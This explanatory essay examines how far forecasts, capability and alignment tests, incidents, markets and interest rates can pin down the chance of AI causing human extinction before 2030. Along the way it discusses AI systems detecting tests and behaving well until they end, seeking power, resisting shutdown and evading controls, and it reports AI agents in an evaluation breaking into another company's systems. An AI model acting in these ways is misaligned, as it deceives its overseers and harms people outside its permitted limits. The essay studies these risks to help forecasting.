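FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), used a more systematic method, based on hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, using the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors. They then named an event that would change their estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Next, they imagined that it had happened and looked for a later event that would change their estimate again. The resulting tree shows how much each event along a path would multiply the risk.

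The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise conditions, and eight superforecasters rated them. On average, the questions with a 2030 deadline were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative of them asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% on the scale where being told the outcome scores 100%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

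Asking experts for warning signs therefore seems to work better than choosing questions people like to forecast. However, a question that scores 3.55% still leaves most of the uncertainty. The scores are also rough, because there were only eight raters and some of their forecasts took less than a minute. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, but its deadline was 2050.

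The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and alignment. These kinds of evidence are easier to judge separately because each bears on a different part of how AI could cause extinction.

### What capability tests measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given probability of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve of this form:

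P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

In May 2026, METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, was at least 16 hours. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. To see what different rates of growth would imply, we can start from 16 hours and extend the trend over the nearly 44 months to the end of 2029:

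horizon = 16 hours × 2^(months elapsed/doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2029 | In working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 1,200 hours | 0.6 |
| 4 months | about 32,000 hours | 16 |
| 89 days | about 520,000 hours | 260 |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. Seven months is roughly the doubling time in METR's original 2025 results, and four months is closer to the pace of more recent models. In January, METR (2026) calculated the 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024. Starting from 32 hours instead of 16 would only double each result, but shortening the doubling time from seven months to 89 days would multiply the result by more than 400.

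There are good reasons to doubt that the line can be extended so far. As the tasks became too easy, the results grew more sensitive to how researchers analysed them. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal steps in difficulty, so nobody knows how much harder a 30,000-hour task is than a 16-hour one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

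METR released newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when AI systems designed new tests for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

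Performance at work may also lag behind performance on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, where the work is messier. At OpenAI, he says, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. But METR's investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Both findings could be correct, because scores on well-defined tests can rise faster than usefulness in a laboratory.

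### Why task length is not extinction risk

Even an exact time horizon for December 2029 would not give the probability of extinction. The METR tasks used to measure it have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. An AI trying to wipe out humanity would face people trying to stop it, and much of the work would be physical. Success on the tasks also would not show that an AI controlled the equipment it needed or would try to harm people.

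In the four-step calculation for 2030, capability tests mainly affect the first step, the probability that AI systems capable of overpowering humanity will exist in time. If strong test results led the person with the low inputs to raise that probability from 5% to 100%, her total would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500,000. If weak results led the person with the high inputs to lower it from 60% to 5%, her total would fall from 3.6% to 0.3%. Both changes are substantial, but the high total would still be 18,000 times the low one in the first case and 30,000 times in the second.

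Researchers could also test AI systems for capabilities that matter for the later steps, such as running a power station without people or designing a virus that spreads more easily. RAND's work on the requirements for extinction would help them choose these tests. If a system failed a test, that would be reassuring about that system, but less so about its successors.

### Why a capability ceiling expires

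The strongest evidence that AI won't kill everyone next week is that current systems aren't capable of it. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, considered today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, these systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

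This puts an upper limit on the risk from existing systems. But the question covers every system people build before 2030, and the limit applies to a new system only if somebody repeats the tests on it or shows that its abilities can't have grown enough to matter.

Researchers can try to forecast how long a limit on AI capabilities will last. *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, estimated how difficult a task AI systems could complete without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because people can read written reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time, could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The researchers expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6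 Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The level they had expected around 2030 had probably arrived within months of their forecast.

Faster progress shortens every such margin. Suppose engineers calculate that, at the old rate, AI systems are three years away from being able to evade their controls. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the margin is about 19 months, or between 13 and 24 months using METR's error range for Anthropic. A safety argument that seemed to cover the whole period before 2030 would then stop holding in 2028 or earlier.

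Outsiders may also be testing the wrong systems. METR's investigation covered unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally, so a ceiling based on public models could already be out of date. Company secrecy makes this harder to check. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that the published version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers can give some weight to METR's judgement, but a second team can't repeat the analysis without the missing evidence.

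### What alignment tests can show

Researchers use capability tests to show what an AI system can do, and alignment tests to try to find out what it will do when it has a choice. The alignment results are relevant to whether AI systems would act against human control.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has dangerous goals. A safe system always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4%. But if half of all dangerous systems detect the test and behave well until it ends, a dangerous system passes 55% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 12%. As systems get better at detecting tests, passing becomes weaker evidence of safety.

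A failure can be more informative, but people disagree about what it means. FRI asked participants to suppose that researchers had published at least four examples of AI systems in different fields developing goals such as acquiring resources or preserving themselves. Some researchers worry about these goals because they would help an AI achieve almost any other goal. The median worried expert thought there was a 65% chance that such examples would be published, and the median sceptic 14%. Yet the typical member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk if this had happened. One participant thought such examples were "not very difficult to demonstrate".

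Practical evidence had more effect. FRI also asked about a case in which an AI that had cost at least $10 million sought power and its developers then tried to disable it. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.20% if this happened by 2030 and 0.12% if it didn't, compared with 30% and 17.8% for the worried experts. Both estimates rose by about the same proportion, so the event would make both groups more worried without bringing them much closer together.

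Forecasters also have to interpret a test the same way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it would take for an AI to "avoid being deactivated" in the question about METR. The AI might only have to rent computers from several companies and restart a copy whenever someone switched one off, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. Two forecasters with different interpretations could see the same test result and disagree about whether the event had happened.

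### What real incidents can show

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss as artificial. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that AI agents can cause harm outside the limits their developers intended, so anyone who had thought this nearly impossible before 2030 should raise their estimate of the chance that AI acts against human control.

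The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into a company doesn't require an AI to defeat governments, run factories or reach people in isolated communities. The incident also doesn't show that the agents sought power for its own sake, since a system can cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal badly. Someone reasoning correctly might multiply her estimate by ten after such a break-in, or hardly change it if she had already expected one.

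More serious incidents could move people's estimates in opposite directions. FRI asked people how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AI had caused two separate events that killed large and increasing numbers of people. On a version of the question that took about an hour, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, while the worried experts' median was 17% if the events happened and 23.4% if they didn't. On a ten-minute version, the worried experts' median was 37% if the events happened and 23.3% if they didn't. A likely explanation is that the deaths would show that AI is dangerous but might also persuade governments to control it. Using an incident as evidence requires judging both effects.

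A year without serious incidents would be somewhat reassuring, especially if companies were giving AI more power during that year. But it would be weak evidence against the danger from a system that could hide its preparations, because the year before an attack might look peaceful too.

### What safeguards can change

Unlike tests, safeguards can change the risk as well as reveal it. But a law requiring companies to test AI before deployment would not change either group's median estimate, although the median worried expert gave such a law an 80% chance of passing by 2030. A requirement to test doesn't ensure that the tests work or that anyone acts on the results.

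News of a safeguard may also be evidence that people have discovered a danger. Towns with flood walls probably flood more often than towns without them, because people build walls where rivers are dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered this, so their answers about regulation reflected both the law's expected effects and what its passing would suggest about AI. Someone could therefore believe that a law would make people safer and still become more worried when a government passed it.

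An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the worried experts' median estimate from about 22% to 9%. Six months is a small part of the time until 2100, so they may have been responding mainly to what a pause would show about governments' ability to cooperate. The delay itself matters more for the 2030 question. Someone who expects dangerous systems in September 2029 could reasonably think a six-month pause would delay them into 2030.

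If countries stopped all development of more capable systems until 2030, and inspectors could confirm it, the estimate would fall much further. The upper limit for today's systems would then hold for nearly the whole period, except where people found new uses for existing models. This would be better evidence than any single test, although a hidden project could undermine it. It would lower only the risk before 2030, since development could resume afterward.

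### Agreeing about evidence without agreeing about risk

Two people can agree about how strong a piece of new evidence is and still have estimates that differ by the same factor as before. Suppose Maya puts the chance that AI causes extinction before 2030 at 0.1% and Tom puts it at 0.0001%, or one in a million. A new test gives a result that both consider five times as likely if AI will cause extinction by then as if it won't. Maya's estimate rises to about 0.5% and Tom's to about 0.0005%, so hers is still about a thousand times his.

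Tom would need eight independent results of this strength to reach 28%, and by then Maya would be at 99.7%. Eight tests of the same model would not count as eight independent results if they all detected the same fault. Evidence that strong would probably include events so alarming that people would understand them without a forecaster's explanation.

Two people who disagree about the risk could converge much faster if they agreed on how high it would be after each possible result. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Almost all of their disagreement is about whether the boom will happen, which the first person gives a 1% chance and the second 44%. Once they find out whether it happened, they will nearly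 agree about the risk.

For extinction before 2030, a comparable question might be whether, by the middle of 2029, AI can keep running without people to maintain it. That ability is one of RAND's four requirements. If Maya and Tom accepted the requirement, a clear no would bring both their estimates close to zero. A clear yes would help much less, because they might still disagree about whether an AI would attack and whether it could reach everyone. FRI didn't find a question that worked nearly as well as the imaginary boom, so the people in its study disagreed about more than a single fact.

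### How a short deadline helps and hurts

A deadline about three years away makes some evidence more useful. By 2100, an AI might have weapons or machines that nobody has thought of yet, but an extinction before 2030 would probably have to use technology that already exists or is in development. Researchers can study those technologies and count the factories, robots and power stations. If a factory takes two years to build, one that has to be working by the middle of 2029 must be under construction by the middle of 2027. If inspectors found no such construction by then, that would be evidence against an extinction before 2030 that depended on a new factory, but not against one by 2100.

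The time needed to kill everyone also matters more each month. If reaching the last isolated communities would take at least a year, a catastrophe that begins in February 2029 can't cause extinction before the deadline. A forecaster who accepts this can lower her estimate as 2029 approaches, even if AI is becoming more dangerous. She still has to allow for the possibility that an AI finds a much faster method.

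Researchers have little time before 2030 to learn from what they measure. METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its time-horizon tests on a model, and its investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In May 2026, METR's tracker had no results for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Researchers might need months more to understand a surprising result and repeat it, and companies could train another generation of systems in that time. An annual survey started now would produce only three or four sets of answers before 2030.

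Alarming evidence can also arrive sooner than reassuring evidence. If METR found tomorrow that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, FRI's question would resolve as yes immediately. It can't resolve as no until 31 December 2030, a year after the deadline for extinction.

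## Why markets and survival to 2030 could not confirm a number

Neither a market price nor humanity's survival to 2030 could confirm a probability of extinction. Markets often forecast elections well because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit from it, so a market might seem likely to produce a better figure for extinction than a survey. The outcome might also seem to offer a test, since humanity will either have survived to 1 January 2030 or not.

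### Bets that nobody can collect

A prediction market sells shares that pay, say, £1 if an event happens. If a share in an election candidate costs 60p, a trader who gives her a 70% chance of winning expects to make 10p by buying one. Purchases like this push the price towards traders' estimates of the probability.

A bet on human extinction pays only when the bettor is dead, so it is worth nothing to a selfish trader, whether he puts the risk at one in a million or at 90%. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Enrico Fermi invited colleagues to bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Nobody who bet on the whole world could have collected. *AI Doom Markets* lists similar bets, including one on whether an AI that wiped out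 humanity would settle the other bets correctly.

People who bet against extinction can collect their winnings, but only in 2030. If savings earn 4% a year, 89p in the bank grows to £1 in 37 months, so nobody gains by paying more than 89p for a share that pays £1 if humanity survives until 2030. A survival share and an extinction share together cost £1, so traders have no financial reason to push the price of extinction below 11p, even if they all think extinction is impossible. Someone who fears extinction has no reason to prefer the bank either, because their savings would also be worthless if humanity died out. The price can therefore depend more on interest rates than on the risk.

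Manifold, a website where people trade with play money, has a market on human extinction from any cause before 2030. It settles as "no" if even one human is alive on 1 January 2030. The market's creator commented that the incentives that make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy when the question is extinction. He also noted that its price was lower than in a separate market on AI wiping out humanity, although extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI.

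On another Manifold market, the price of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 was 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to the website Accrue. At that price, a bet on survival would earn about 16% over more than 73 years, or 0.2% a year, so someone who thinks 14% is far too high has little reason to push the price down by betting on survival.

Traders can instead bet on a smaller catastrophe, so that the winners are alive to collect. The price of Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was 5% in March 2025, but only seven people had traded. Yudkowsky commented that an AI that killed that many people would usually kill everyone, so the bet is mainly about the less likely case in which Manifold can still pay. If he is right, the price isn't even an upper limit on the risk of extinction.

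Organisers could also close a market before the deadline and let traders keep any profit from price changes. This gives people who expect extinction a reason to trade, but it rewards them for predicting what other traders will believe on closing day.

### Loans repaid after the deadline

A loan solves the payment problem by giving the worried person the money first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study the economics of AI, imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction next year. She should be willing to borrow $10 at any interest rate below 100%. At 100% she would owe $20, but she sees only a 50% chance of being alive to repay it, so her expected repayment is $10.

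The same reasoning works for 2030. If an ordinary borrower would repay £112.85 on a £100 loan after 37 months, which is 4% a year, someone who puts the chance of extinction at p should accept a repayment of up to:

£112.85/(1 − p)

| Borrower's probability of extinction before 2030 | Most she should agree to repay |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | £112.85 |
| 0.02% | £112.88 |
| 1% | £113.99 |
| 10% | £125.39 |

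A loan like this could show whether someone who says 10% means it. But it could hardly distinguish between the XPT's two medians for 2030, because the repayments they imply differ by only 2 or 3 pence. The lender's worry that the borrower might lose her job would affect the terms far more. A cautious person might also refuse a large loan even if she believed in the danger, since she would be ruined if she spent the money and survived. Even a loan that worked perfectly would show only what the borrower believes.

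### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that ordinary lending already contains information about AI. They look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation, and use a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, and ρ measures how much they prefer having money now, partly because they might die before they can spend it. People have little or no reason to save if they expect to be dead or much richer, so less money is available to borrow and interest rates rise. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

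The 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little probability on transformative AI, whether wonderful or deadly, arriving within ten years. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

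There is some evidence that people plan less for the future when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no evidence on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction.

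Even if investors behave as the equation predicts, interest rates can't show how likely extinction is. In a model by Chow and colleagues, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that transformative AI kills everyone rises from 0 to 100%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that extra money is useless both to people who have died and to people who already have everything they could buy, so "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on prices.

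A risk of extinction before 2030 would also have only a tiny effect on interest rates. A 1% chance spread evenly over 37 months would add about a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate on a loan of that length. A 0.02% chance would add less than a hundredth of a point. For comparison, the 30-year real rate rose by about two points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

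Fear of AI could even lower interest rates, because people who expect a disaster that leaves survivors may save more to live on afterwards. And if AI killed everyone without warning, investors might never get to correct their mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) separately objects that economic growth isn't really one thing.

So far, bond investors have responded to new AI models in the opposite way to what the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates when companies released major AI models. Interest rates on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

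In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release could have lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that comes to nearly three points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3%, unless it rose again between releases. Lower expected growth in consumption could also explain the falls in bond yields.

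Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing fears of extinction could explain all of the change in bond prices. Two bonds that mature on the same day, only one of which is protected against inflation, are both worthless if everyone is dead by then. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore move both prices by the same proportion. For longer bonds, one price moved more than the other, so something else must explain at least part of the change. AI might have shifted wealth towards people who save more, or improved the government's expected finances. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't determine which explanation is right.

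The best argument for trusting markets is that prices sometimes reflect facts the public doesn't know. Chow and colleagues give the example of the 1986 explosion of the Space Shuttle Challenger, after which investors seem to have identified the company responsible before anyone had released definitive information. But that company was at fault, and people who knew its products could trade on their knowledge. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether AI will cause extinction before 2030, so investors may only be combining the same guesses that forecasters make.

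### What survival would show

Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction before 2030 is either 25% or 0.0001%, and considers the two equally likely. If the first figure is right, people survive 75% of the time, and if the second is right, they almost always do. By Bayes' rule, survival changes the weight on 25% to:

(0.5 × 0.75)/(0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.999999) ≈ 43%

The table repeats the calculation for two smaller risks. In each case the alternative is 0.0001%, and both figures start with a weight of 50%. The last column gives the weight that an observer on another planet should put on the higher figure after watching humanity die out.

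| Higher figure | Its weight if humanity survives | Its weight if humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 99.9996% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.02% | 49.995% | 99.5% |

Extinction by 2030 would be strong evidence for a probability of 1% rather than one in a million, but no human would be left to use it. Survival would barely help people choose between the two figures, and philosophers who don't count being alive as evidence would say it doesn't help at all.

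Waiting longer would add little, because AI systems and the people controlling them would change long before humanity had survived enough years to rule out a risk as low as 1%.

People could learn more from how humanity survived than from survival alone. If investigators found in 2029 that an AI had secretly prepared a deadly virus and failed only because a freezer broke, people should become more worried.

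### How an estimate can change the risk

Unlike a weather forecast, a trusted forecast of extinction could change the likelihood of what it predicts. Suppose the risk before 2030 is 10% if companies continue as they are and 2% if governments enforce a pause in AI development, and that governments will order a pause if a trusted study puts the risk at 5% or more. If the study reports 10%, governments order the pause and the risk falls to 2%. If it reports 2%, they do nothing and the risk stays at 10%. Any other figure would also be wrong, because the risk ends up at either 2% or 10%.

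A correct figure can exist if governments respond more gradually. Suppose the chance of a pause is ten times the reported risk, x, up to a maximum of 100%. The actual risk is then:

2% × 10x + 10% × (1 − 10x) = 10% − 0.8x

This equals x when x is about 5.6%. If the study reports 5.6%, there is a 56% chance of a pause, and the reported risk is correct. But the researchers could find this figure only by predicting how governments would respond to it. It would also be less useful to a minister deciding whether to order a pause, who needs to know that the risk is 10% without a pause and 2% with one.

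A low estimate can also become wrong because people believe it. If companies believed the risk was one in a million, they might test their systems less carefully and so raise the risk.

Researchers therefore have to state which policies they assume. Malcolm Sharpe objected that AI has no clear baseline without precautions, but researchers could choose a specific set of policies as the baseline, as budget forecasters often do when they assume current laws will stay in force. For example, researchers could assume that every AI law and company safety policy in force on 1 December 2026 remains unchanged until 2030.

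That would make it easier to compare policies, but it wouldn't fully answer Sharpe. A company might have promised to add "appropriate safeguards" if a future model proves dangerous, and the researchers would have to guess what those would be and how well they would work. Two teams could make different guesses and get different probabilities from the same written policy.

The outcome can't show what would have happened under a policy that nobody tried. If governments ordered a pause and everyone survived, supporters could credit the pause, while critics could say there had never been any danger. The 10% risk without a pause would remain an untested estimate.

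### Whether there is one true probability

Some events have a probability that doesn't depend on who is estimating it. If a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within three years, according to standard physics, nobody can get a better estimate by studying that atom more closely. A physicist can confirm the figure by watching a large number of identical atoms.

The probability of an asteroid impact, by contrast, depends on the observations available. When astronomers gave 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, the asteroid was already on a path that would almost certainly miss. The figure was right for the observations they had, but better measurements would have put it close to zero.

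Extinction by AI is probably more like an asteroid strike than the radioactive decay of an atom. Some of the facts that matter may already be settled, such as whether present training methods would give a much more powerful system dangerous goals. Others depend on discoveries and decisions that people have yet to make. A forecaster might say 5% because she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that these facts will combine to make extinction almost certain. Someone who knew all the facts might put the probability near 0% or 100%.

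There could still be a correct probability for the evidence available on a particular date. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is a market on what that probability was in 2023. Its creator plans to ask experts in 2100 what chance people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Traders put the answer at 38%. The market avoids the problem that extinction would kill anyone who correctly bet on it, but the experts will know what happened and will have to set that knowledge aside.

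Astronomers in 2100 could repeat the calculation for 2024 YR4 from only the sightings made before 18 February 2025, and they should get about 3.1% again. But AI experts could review everything people knew in 2023 and still disagree about the probability that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, unless someone had found a method for calculating it by then.
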